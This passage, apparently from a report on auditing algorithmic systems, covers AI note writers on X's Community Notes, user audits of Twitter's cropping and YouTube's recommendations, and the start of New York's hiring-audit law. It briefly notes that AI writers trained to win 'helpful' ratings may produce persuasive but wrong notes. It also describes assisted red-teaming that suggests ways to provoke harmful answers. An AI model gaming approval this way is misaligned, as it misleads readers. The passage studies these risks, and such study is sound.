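If 15 of a writer's 100 notes are rated helpful, 5 are rated not helpful and 80 get neither verdict, its hit rate is 10% and its daily quota is 50 notes. A rate of 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. The main calculation covers two weeks and ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer isn't penalized when few people see a post. The quota also cannot exceed five times the writer's recent daily average, and it drops to two notes a day if eight of the writer's last ten notes with a verdict were rated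 not helpful.

This is a demanding standard. On a similar measure, 10.4% of human-written notes succeed and 9.0% are judged unhelpful, and subtracting the second figure from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

Under the quota, a program's record determines how widely it can be used, whereas Wikipedia's approvals group decides after a short trial. The quota also rewards programs for avoiding divisive subjects. A note that many people rate but the two sides disagree on stays undecided and lowers the hit rate, so an AI writer can get a bigger quota by correcting fake animal videos than by correcting claims about elections.

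### What the AI writers added

Miller and colleagues reported that AI writers helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%. They compared the four weeks before the first AI writer arrived with four weeks in August and September 2026. Laprevotte notes that between these periods, in late 2025, X introduced a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, which may account for part of the rise.

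In June 2026, the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while its notes received only 22% of the ratings. X runs it, though this was not widely known until the autumn. Indicator, a publication about online deception, had reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May, and it described the people running them as a few hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, later reported that six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of the AI notes in September and 55% of all notes rated helpful.

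These figures suggest that everyone else's output has fallen. For every 100 notes that X showed before AI writers arrived, it showed 186 a year later. X's own accounts wrote about 102 of those, leaving about 84 for human contributors and the other AI writers. Some people may have stopped writing notes, or the Community Writer may have reached the same posts first.

Software also makes most of the choices before volunteers see a note. The Community Writer uses one model to predict which posts will attract a successful note, two versions of X's Grok model to research and draft notes, and several other models to reject weak drafts. In June it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were shown. Another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Raters can still block the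 remaining notes, but they cannot restore any that the software has rejected or deleted.

Users influence which posts AI writers cover, because they choose from lists of posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok whether a claim is true. A human contributor can also write a competing note on any post. In June, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no proposed AI note.

### A test on the same posts

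In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note and wrote the notes. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters of every political leaning were more likely to call the AI notes helpful than the human notes.

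| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes: average share of "helpful" ratings | Human notes: average share of "helpful" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| **Neutral** | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| **Right** | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Yet X showed only 13.07% of AI notes, compared with 18.02% of human notes. Timing probably explains much of this gap. A person can write a note as soon as they see a post, but an AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes received a median of 22. By Laprevotte's formula, a note whose ratings average 0.5 above expectation would pass with 51 ratings, scoring 0.43, but fail with 22, scoring 0.36.

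Li and Bakker tried to correct for this disadvantage in several ways. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 405. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time.

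The AI writer's main weakness was correcting posts that didn't need it. Raters who disliked a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if AI had written it (37%) than if a person had (26%), often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, seems to contradict these publication rates. It found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and only 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. But it compared all notes, regardless of post. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people also write notes on obscure posts that hardly anyone will see. Li and Bakker's study is better evidence about quality because it compares notes on the same posts, although it tested only one AI writer.

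### Asking the AI to revise

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which let raters suggest changes as well as rate. Grok drafts each note and, after contributors respond, decides whether to produce a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes all 19,146 versions up to early May and the 211,850 ratings and suggestions people made on them.

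About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% concerned whether the post needed a note at all. Grok used the suggestions more as corrections than as instructions. It adopted 38% of criticisms of sources but only 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a value judgement, and it rarely acted on the roughly 5% of suggestions that objected to using AI for notes.

On average, the final versions were more helpful than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Frequent raters tended to make more useful suggestions, while strongly partisan raters tended to make less useful ones. These findings are correlational because contributors chose which notes to work on.

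Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Collaborative notes attracted a median of five raters, and each new version had to collect new ratings. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Revision improves a note but uses up the rater attention it needs to be published. Collaborative notes still covered some neglected posts, as 76.5% of the posts they addressed had no other proposed note.

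### Too few ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at X, had foreseen this shortage. Their paper, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argued that AI should help write notes while only people rate them. It warned that AI could produce more notes than volunteers could rate, and that human writers might lose interest.

DiResta reported that 88% of all notes were waiting for more ratings by October 2026. That share had barely changed in three years, so AI writers did not create the backlog, but they haven't cleared it either. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for a note to be shown. Indicator reported that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025.

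Many of these notes would probably succeed if more people rated them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that met every main requirement except the score. A third of them would have passed if further ratings had resembled those they already had. But 44% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day, as volunteers moved on to newer stories.

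X could require less evidence before publishing a note. Laprevotte proposed publishing a note if its ratings were at least as strong as those of several notes X had already published, on eight measures of support and opposition from both sides. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not, and raters judged these about as good as the notes that only X's system had published. The rule would also have missed about a quarter of the notes X published. Requiring less evidence would save raters' attention but give less protection against a small group that organises quickly.

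Another possibility is to use ratings more carefully. The R Street Institute calculated that it took 304 ratings to produce one successful AI note and 908 to produce one successful human note. As part of this effort, the Community Writer's early deletions save volunteers' time by predicting what they would decide. This is reasonable for hopeless notes but gives the software more control over borderline ones.

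### When the two sides disagree about facts

More volunteers would not help with every note. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. One post had 4.6 million views. DiResta (2026) reported in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people wrote notes to correct the claim, but none reached the necessary agreement. Notes by AI writers also failed.

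The same thing seems to have happened before the November midterms. According to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), the watchdog NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the elections. Four of the false claims came from X's owner, Elon Musk. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the figure does not describe X as a whole, but voters had good reason to want these claims checked.

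The formula publishes a note only if both sides support it, so a side that rejects a well-documented fact can keep the correction hidden. When a post has no note, readers cannot tell whether the post is accurate, nobody has checked it, or the raters are deadlocked.

The requirement still helps, because people who distrust professional fact-checkers may accept a correction that their own side has endorsed. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. But the correction usually arrives late. Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most misleading posts have passed their peak.

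### Raters who work together

Organised groups can exploit the need for agreement. Indicator found five accounts that seemed to work together during the 2024 British election to protect posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote their own notes saying no correction was necessary. An unusually high share of the notes on 84 posts then disappeared. Indicator could not tell who controlled the accounts.

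*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the scoring software on more than 15,000 simulated sets of ratings. It found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could be enough to suppress all the helpful notes with a particular slant while leaving the rest almost unaffected. Simulated raters may be more disciplined than real ones, but the British case suggests that a handful of accounts can matter when most notes have so few ratings.

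A possible defence is to give reliable raters more influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) pointed out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the formula adjusts for viewpoint but otherwise gives all raters equal influence over a note's quality. They proposed estimating each rater's quality as well, which should produce a verdict from fewer ratings and make manipulation harder. It would also move Community Notes away from one person, one vote, and somebody would have to decide what makes a rater good.

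### Helpful is not the same as accurate

Even honest raters may not open a note's sources. Their "helpful" ratings are a proxy for whether a note is accurate and useful, and the Community Writer includes a model trained to write notes that people will find helpful. Li and colleagues warned that such training could produce notes that are persuasive and neutral in tone but wrong. An AI writer can also assemble an impressive set of links for a bad argument much faster than a volunteer can read them.

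A study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, found 97% of them entirely accurate, but it predates AI writers. In Li and Bakker's test, the AI notes cited sources with better reputations than the human notes did. Raters who disliked a note were about as likely to call it incorrect if an AI wrote it as if a human did. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show how often raters approve false AI notes. Measuring that would require independently checking a sample of published notes.

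Finding evidence can be difficult for the AI too. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes running an AI writer from outside X. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published. Using X's own posts as sources would have cost money. DiResta approved every note before the bot submitted it.

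Li and colleagues suggested having one AI attack a note while another defends it, so that the rater judges an argument instead of assessing the note unaided. This could expose a misused source, but it gives more work to volunteers who are already short of time.

### X writes the rules

Volunteers on Community Notes detect misleading posts and judge notes. X sets the standards, including the 0.40 threshold, the penalties, the entry checks and the quotas, and can change them without the raters' consent. Wikipedia's volunteers, by contrast, write the policy that governs their bots. X also operates the largest AI writer, which competes under the rules X sets.

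Miller and colleagues stressed that the Community Writer has no private access to the system and obeys the same quotas as other AI writers. DiResta thought it still had an advantage, because X can afford to draft hundreds of thousands of notes and can search its own posts for free. The Community Writer's notes were no better than those of other leading AI writers, with about 9% rated helpful.

Publishing the code and data limits X's power somewhat, because outsiders can recalculate scores, measure the backlog and notice a change in the formula, though they cannot reverse it. Most research on Community Notes depends on this published material. Unless a regulator intervenes, as the EU can under its Digital Services Act, the volunteers' only real sanction is to stop rating, which would mean fewer corrections on X.

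### From notes to decisions about people

Approving a note is much easier than approving a decision about a person. Everything a rater needs is public, unlike a benefits claimant's file, and a mistake usually means readers miss a correction or see a bad one for a few hours.

Leaving a welfare case undecided is also more harmful than leaving a note undecided. X can hide a note forever if too few people rate it, but a family whose claim was never decided would be left without money. Volunteers on X rate whatever interests them, whereas every claimant needs an answer, including those with long and tedious files. A note needs at least 10 ratings, so an office that applied the same minimum to 1,000 decisions a day would need at least 10,000 ratings a day.

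Agreement across political viewpoints is also the wrong test for an individual claim. If the law entitles a disabled person to a payment, the office should pay it even if half the raters disapprove of such payments. Bridging suits an earlier stage better, when the public is choosing general rules, such as how many false accusations of fraud are acceptable. Anthropic's consultation similarly selected principles that appealed to both groups of participants.

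The quota is easier to transfer. An agency could let a new program handle 50 cases a day, have trained staff check a random sample against the full files, and allow more only if the error rate stayed low. The agency would have to choose the sample itself. If the program picked its own cases, as X's AI writers do, it could build up an excellent record on easy ones.

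## Audits by users and data donors: Twitter's photo cropping and YouTube's recommendations

In user-led audits, ordinary users find, test or document a system's faults, usually without asking the operator. The main weakness of these audits is that volunteers choose which faults to report, which can make a system look worse than it is. In a related method, data donation, volunteers share records of what a system showed them so that others can study it. Between 2020 and 2022, users ran audits of Twitter and used both methods on YouTube. Twitter changed its product, while YouTube disputed the findings.

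### Testing the cropping tool in public

In 2018 Twitter (now X) began using a machine-learning model to crop large photographs for previews. The model had learned from records of people's eye movements. It scored each part of a picture for saliency, or how likely a person is to look there first, and the software cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point.

On 18 September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only Madland, who has lighter skin, and still did after he swapped the two faces.

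Other users then ran their own tests, which *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) traced in detail. The best-known test placed Barack Obama at one end of a long picture and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that this might be because McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

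Each swap ruled out one explanation, but most of these tests used only a few photographs, and another company's software could crop the same picture differently. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane found in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* that Google's cropping tool would have picked Obama and that Apple's model would have focused on McConnell's tie. One Twitter user ran a more systematic test of 92 trials, using a standard set of photographs on a plain white background, and found that Twitter's software chose the Black face more often.

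Twitter replied on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The company said it had tested the model before adopting it, with 200 trials for each pair of groups, and had found no racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published those tests, and promised to do more.

### What posted examples can prove

A single report can prove some faults. Guests on Booking.com noticed that a hotel they had given the lowest mark for everything still received 2.5 out of 10, a score that the lowest marks should never produce.

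A preference for lighter faces can only be seen in how often the software picks each group, because even fair software must leave someone out when two faces don't fit in a preview. Posted examples are a poor guide to that frequency, since users may share one result more often than the other. Suppose 2,000 users each upload a picture of one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person. Of the users whose preview shows the lighter face, 30% post it, because it fits the story that everyone is discussing. Only 3% of those who get the darker face post theirs.

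| | Fair software | Software that picks the lighter face 54% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Previews showing the lighter face** | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| **Previews showing the darker face** | 1,000 | 920 |
| **Posts showing the lighter face chosen** | 300 | 324 |
| **Posts showing the darker face chosen** | 30 | 28 |
| **Share of posts in which the lighter face wins** | 91% | 92% |

Readers would see almost the same evidence in both cases, and it would look damning. Collecting more posts wouldn't remove the distortion, because it comes from who posts.

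A random sample removes this distortion because nobody's reaction affects which previews get counted, but the sample still has to be big enough. With 200 random trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a test would miss the bias about four times in five if the software picked the lighter face 54% of the time. With 10,000 trials, the margin falls to 1 point, which is small enough to distinguish 54% from 50%. Twitter may therefore have tested its software honestly but with too small a sample.

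### Twitter's larger study

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reported the larger test the company had promised. All three researchers worked at Twitter. They collected 2,788 photographs of celebrities whose gender and ethnic group were on record, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the most salient point. They did this 10,000 times per pair. If the software were fair, the most salient point would have fallen in each group's photograph about half the time.

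| Comparison | Group chosen more often | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Women and men** | Women | 58% |
| **White and Black people** | White people | 54% |
| **White and Black women** | White women | 57% |
| **White and Black men** | White men | 52% |
| **White women and Black men** | White women | 63.5% |

The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but it was much smaller than the posted examples suggested. These figures come from celebrity portraits, only 213 of which showed white women. They don't measure how many previews went wrong on Twitter, where people post holiday snaps and screenshots. Measuring that would have required a random sample of pictures users had uploaded.

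Yee and colleagues suspected that the model favoured strong contrast, such as light skin against a dark background. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Contrast may also explain why the 92 trials on a white background had favoured Black faces, but they called this explanation speculative.

They also investigated complaints that the software cropped pictures to women's bodies. Among 100 tall pictures of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head, and those usually centred on something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues found such crops far more often when they tested the kind of picture in which users had seen the problem. They collected 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, in front of logo-covered walls. Twitter's software cropped 138 of them (41%)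 to the body, because it focused on a logo or an accessory. Google's tool came close to doing so in three, and Apple's model in none.

The two results are compatible because a fault can be rare across all pictures but common in one kind, and a random sample of 100 may contain hardly any of that kind. Researchers learned from the users' complaints which kind of picture to examine, and the random sample showed that the problem was not general.

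Yee and colleagues recommended dropping this kind of cropping and giving users control, rather than adjusting the model until every group reached 50%. Even a perfectly balanced model would still decide how people appeared in their own posts, a harm the fairness measure did not capture. In *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*, published in May 2021, Twitter agreed that people should make this decision. It had begun testing uncropped photographs on phones in March and now introduced them for everyone, along with an accurate preview for the person posting.

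### Paying people to find bias

Twitter then published the model's code and invited the public to look for other harms. Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Twitter's contest, which opened on 30 July 2021 and lasted a week, was the first to apply the idea to algorithmic bias.

The Next Web (2021) reported that Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500. He altered artificial faces and found that the model gave higher saliency scores to faces that were slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes other entries. One found that the model rarely chose people with white hair in a group, another that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and a third that it favoured emojis with lighter skin.

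To compare such different harms, Twitter used a scoring rubric that gave different numbers of points to different types of harm and counted the entrants' reasoning as well as their code. Outsiders, some with no background in machine learning, found the faults, but the company set the standard and judged the entries.

Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, praised the contest's openness but thought it mainly benefited Twitter. More than 30 individuals and teams entered, and five winners shared $7,000, about two weeks' pay for a software engineer. A member of the company's ethics team said that finding the same biases internally "would have taken us a year". Kayser-Bril also pointed out that cropping was a fairly unimportant algorithm and that users could already test it by posting pictures. Opening the software that ranks posts or targets advertisements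 would have been a much bigger concession. He argued that companies pay well for reports of security flaws because customers and regulators punish breaches, and that they would pay for reports of bias only under similar pressure.

Twitter's openness did not last. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it dismissed members of the Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, which had done this work. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen of them, including the team's head, Rumman Chowdhury. Fortune (2023) listed the team among several AI ethics groups that technology companies had cut to save money. Twitter kept the change to photo cropping, but it no longer had the staff who had answered the complaints, and users had no right to a replacement team.

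### Why some complaints get an answer

Shen and colleagues called what the users had done "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it normally. They found 15 cases and suggested that such an audit can have four phases: somebody notices a problem, word spreads, people form and test explanations, and the operator acts on it. Many audits stop before the last phase.

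They argued that users can find faults that professional testers miss, because some faults appear only in particular settings or to people with particular experience. A team at one company spent months checking image-captioning software for gender and racial bias. The team learned only after the release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

But the response to a fault may depend little on how strong the evidence is. In January 2019 a Twitter user complained that the cropping software had cut the heads off two women in a group photograph and kept those of two men. Hardly anyone joined in, and nothing changed. Shen and colleagues could not explain why the racial complaint spread and this one didn't, since the people who started them had similar numbers of followers. Small-business owners attracted far more attention with their claim that Yelp hid good reviews of firms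 that refused to buy advertising, but their lawsuits failed for lack of evidence. The Booking.com guests were right but attracted little attention, though the company eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied the people who take part in these audits. They collected 17,984 tweets about four cases.

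| Case | Tweets | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Twitter's cropping** | 11,323 | Twitter studied the model and largely stopped using it |
| **ImageNet Roulette**, an art project that exposed offensive labels in a set of training images | 2,813 | About 600,000 images came out of the set |
| **Apple Card**, accused of giving women lower credit limits | 2,408 | A New York regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |
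| **Portrait AI**, an app that made people of colour look white | 1,440 | The app's description gained an apology and a promise to fix the fault, but users kept reporting it |

In each case, most people posted only once. Li and colleagues sorted the tweets into five roles: proposing explanations, collecting evidence, spreading the word, supplying context and expressing anger. They concluded that spreading the word and expressing anger were especially important for getting an answer, even though neither adds evidence.

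This is plausible, but it means that user complaints are an unreliable way to detect problems. A company can wait for a small complaint to die down, and a crowd can force an investigation into a claim that proves to be wrong. Even then, the investigation is useful because it can settle the question. Settling it for Apple Card took a public authority with access to the bank's records. Users could compare only their own credit limits, and a journalist who rejected the regulator's conclusion could not test the algorithm either.

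### Collecting regretted videos from YouTube

YouTube users can't easily compare recommendations because each sees a different selection. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tried to solve this with data donation. In September 2020 it released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report videos they regretted watching, along with a record of how they had reached them.

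By May 2021, 37,380 people had installed the extension, and 1,662 of them, in 91 countries, had sent 3,362 reports. Mozilla published the results that July as *YouTube Regrets*. Research assistants at the University of Exeter watched reported videos and judged that about 12% broke YouTube's rules or came close enough that YouTube should not have recommended them. YouTube had already removed nearly 200 of the reported videos, which had received about 160 million views.

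The study's most quoted figure was that 71% of the regretted videos had come from recommendations. That figure alone doesn't show that recommended videos were worse than others. YouTube had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time, so recommended videos would probably have attracted about that share of the reports even if they were no worse. Volunteers were also 40% more likely to report a video that YouTube had recommended than one they had searched for, which is more informative because it takes into account how often they watched each kind. Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported videos at a 60% higher rate.

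These comparisons may still reflect who took part. About 4% of the people who installed the extension reported anything. The others may have seen nothing regrettable, or may not have bothered to report it. People may also be quicker to blame a video they did not choose. The reports prove that YouTube recommended videos that broke its own rules, but not how often it did so.

YouTube replied that it had made more than 30 changes in the previous year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that "borderline" content reached through recommendations now made up well under 1% of viewing. Both sides could be right, since YouTube's users watch about a billion hours a day, and half of one per cent of that is five million hours. But nobody outside YouTube could check the figure, because YouTube had decided what counted as borderline and only YouTube could draw a random sample of everything its users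 watched.

### Testing YouTube's buttons

Mozilla's second study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), tested whether YouTube's several options for rejecting a recommendation reduced similar recommendations afterwards. Volunteers could answer this question without such a sample, and 22,722 of them donated data covering more than 567 million recommended videos.

The new version of the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned participants to four groups in which pressing the button sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals, such as a dislike, or to a control group in which it sent nothing. Mozilla then checked how many later recommendations resembled a video the participant had rejected. Research assistants compared tens of thousands of pairs of videos by hand, and a model trained on their judgements compared the rest.

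| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Unwanted recommendations left for every 100 in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't recommend channel** | 43% | 57 |
| **Remove from watch history** | 29% | 71 |
| **Dislike** | 12% | 88 |
| **Not interested** | 11% | 89 |

Random assignment made this much stronger evidence than the first study. Without it, a researcher who found that people who often press "Dislike" see many unwanted videos could not tell whether the button was failing or those people were fussier. Here, apart from chance differences, only the signal varied between groups. The participants were volunteers on desktop computers, so the effects might be larger or smaller for other users. Still, the results gave YouTube users good reason to doubt that "Not interested" would remove most similar videos.

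YouTube objected to the standard that Mozilla had used. A spokesperson said that YouTube's controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers, and that the study did not reflect how its systems worked. The objection has some merit, because a person who rejects a violent war video may want no more war videos or may only dislike that one, and Mozilla's measure of similarity could not always distinguish the two. But a button that leaves 89 of every 100 similar videos in place is hard to defend in either case, and YouTube could have explained more clearly what the button does.

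YouTube did not publicly attribute any change to either study. Mozilla could measure the buttons' effect without YouTube's permission but had no way to improve them.

### Shutting out the auditors

Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which published data on political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. Facebook's own advertising archive left out much of the targeting information.

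In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop, saying that its terms prohibit automated data collection. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others connected with the project. This also cut off their access to the advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking popular posts, which they used for other research.

Facebook said it was protecting privacy, as required by its 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later, FTC official Samuel Levine wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook still kept the accounts disabled. It complained more specifically that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers,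 whose names and messages were already public.

From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers used a browser extension from AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaigning group in Berlin, to record what Instagram put in their feeds. An early analysis covered posts by a selected group of creators. Pictures of women in swimwear or underwear, or of bare-chested men, appeared in 21% of the creators' posts but in 30% of their posts that volunteers saw. Facebook, which owns Instagram, called the research flawed.

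In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and might also break EU data protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained other people's posts. Facebook said it would take "more formal" steps if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, which Facebook denied making. The group decided it could not risk a court case against such a large company, so it closed the project in July and deleted the data.

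Nobody had ruled that either project was illegal. The privacy objection deserves an answer, because volunteers' data can include things that aren't theirs to donate, such as a friend's holiday photograph. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing names or recording only what they need. But the company being audited decided whether they had done enough, and it could end either project before a court or regulator considered the question.

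Audits by users also face technical obstacles. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes six ways to audit a platform, including "crowd-sourced" audits with real users. It notes that researchers need a separate tool for each platform, and that these tools often rely on methods that can break when a platform redesigns a web page for unrelated reasons. As of 2021, researchers had tried crowd-sourced audits only on desktop computers, so the results might miss what people see on their phones. Software that impersonates users avoids the need for volunteers, but its invented profiles only approximate real people.

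### New tools for auditing AI

In 2025 and 2026, researchers were building tools to make user audits more systematic, mostly for generative AI. WeAudit guides users through auditing a program that generates images from text. Users explore and examine the images, report problems, and discuss and verify one another's findings. In a several-week field study, they found subtle failures that others had overlooked. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) found that AI practitioners considered the reports useful and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations.

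MonitrLLM applies data donation to chatbots. Its browser extension lets users submit a conversation and say what they wanted from it and whether they got it. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) tested the extension for two weeks with 26 college students, who sent 206 reports on ChatGPT. The students gave their conversations an average satisfaction score of 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations failed at the task, which shows that a high satisfaction score can conceal failures. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one, so a company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest may be counting people who are struggling. The students chose which conversations to report, so 23.1% is not ChatGPT's general failure rate.

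Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, used AI to find possible faults and had people rank them. They started with a list of everyday activities, such as shopping and caring for a sick child. For each activity, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices, then chose between them while playing characters of different races, genders or political views. The researchers kept 506 cases in which the choices differed significantly between groups of characters. Conservative characters, for example, tended to avoid digital options.

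Those cases do not show how common such bias is, as Alexander and colleagues stated. They deliberately searched for differences, allowing up to three further attempts when a situation showed none. Each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference by luck, so the chance of getting at least one in four attempts is up to about 19%. Across the 804 combinations they tested, luck alone could account for roughly 150 cases. Most of the 506 are therefore probably real, but there is no way to tell which.

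The researchers then paid 500 American adults to compare pairs of cases and choose which one in each pair deserved review first, collecting 8,010 choices. Participants gave priority to cases with high stakes, situations that many people face, and cases where every character in a group chose alike. They cared less about the size of the difference. Some also excused stereotypes that they shared, so a crowd reviewing cases can overlook its own prejudices. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when meeting a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic.

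AI can also help auditors, but they may rely on it too heavily. Park and colleagues asked 71 people to test a shopping assistant with and without AI help. In the assisted version, one program suggested ways to provoke a harmful answer, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The share of successful attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with this help. But the auditors often accepted the programs' assessments and drafts with few changes, as officials can do with risk scores.

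Trust in the system under audit can have the same effect. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 21 people examined search results, including one set the researchers had manipulated. After using a ranking program that gave convincing results, participants looked less critically and missed the manipulation.

These tools also have to allow for disagreement about what counts as a fault. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) designed auditing tools with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i. The educators wanted to see whether an answer reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and to trace each source back through the people who had passed the knowledge on, which an ordinary list of links would not show. Zhao and colleagues concluded that communities should decide who audits and what the audit is for,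 and that individuals should not be left to test alone.

None of these projects lets users force an operator to act. Park and colleagues have the closest ties to a company, since several of them work at eBay, but their auditors could only submit reports. Four practitioners they interviewed wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce a failure after trying to fix it. A tool that records this information makes a report harder to dismiss, but the company can still choose not to respond.

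### User audits as a tool for regulators

Hacohen's *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* (2023) argued that regulators should use these audits. Many laws and proposals rely on companies to assess their own algorithms, which creates a conflict of interest. An outside auditor doesn't remove the conflict if the company supplies all the data, and may make matters worse by giving the company an undeserved seal of approval.

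Users can provide further evidence because they see what the system does to them. Hacohen distinguished audits that users lead, as on Twitter, from those in which they assist a professional, as Mozilla's volunteers did. A regulator could compare a platform's official account of which posts it removes with records from people whose posts have disappeared. He suggested that the law might also reward users who report suspicious removals.

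Such audits are not necessarily impartial, although Hacohen called them so because they do not depend on the platform for information. The Yelp business owners were independent of Yelp but had a great deal to gain from being right. Donated records are most useful as a check on what a company reports. If it reports that it removes almost no lawful posts and volunteers produce 500 examples of such removals, a regulator with inspection powers has reason to demand a random sample of all removals, which volunteers cannot compel the company to supply.

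This works only if the volunteers' tools keep running. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to be able to penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits. The EU has since given approved researchers a legal right to request some platform data, but that right does not by itself protect a volunteer's browser extension. Under the institute's proposal, Facebook could still have raised its privacy concerns about the New York and Berlin projects, but it would have risked a penalty if a regulator found that those concerns did not justify stopping the research.

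## New York City's hiring law: mandatory bias audits and enforcement by complaint

Twitter and YouTube could ignore or shut out the users who audited them, but New York City gave employers less choice. In July 2023 it became the first place in the world to enforce a law requiring independent bias audits of commercial decision software, specifically programs that screen people for jobs and promotions. The law relied on private auditors to test the programs, applicants to report employers who broke the rules, and a city agency to fine those employers. Few employers published an audit, and almost nobody complained.

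### Who does what

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
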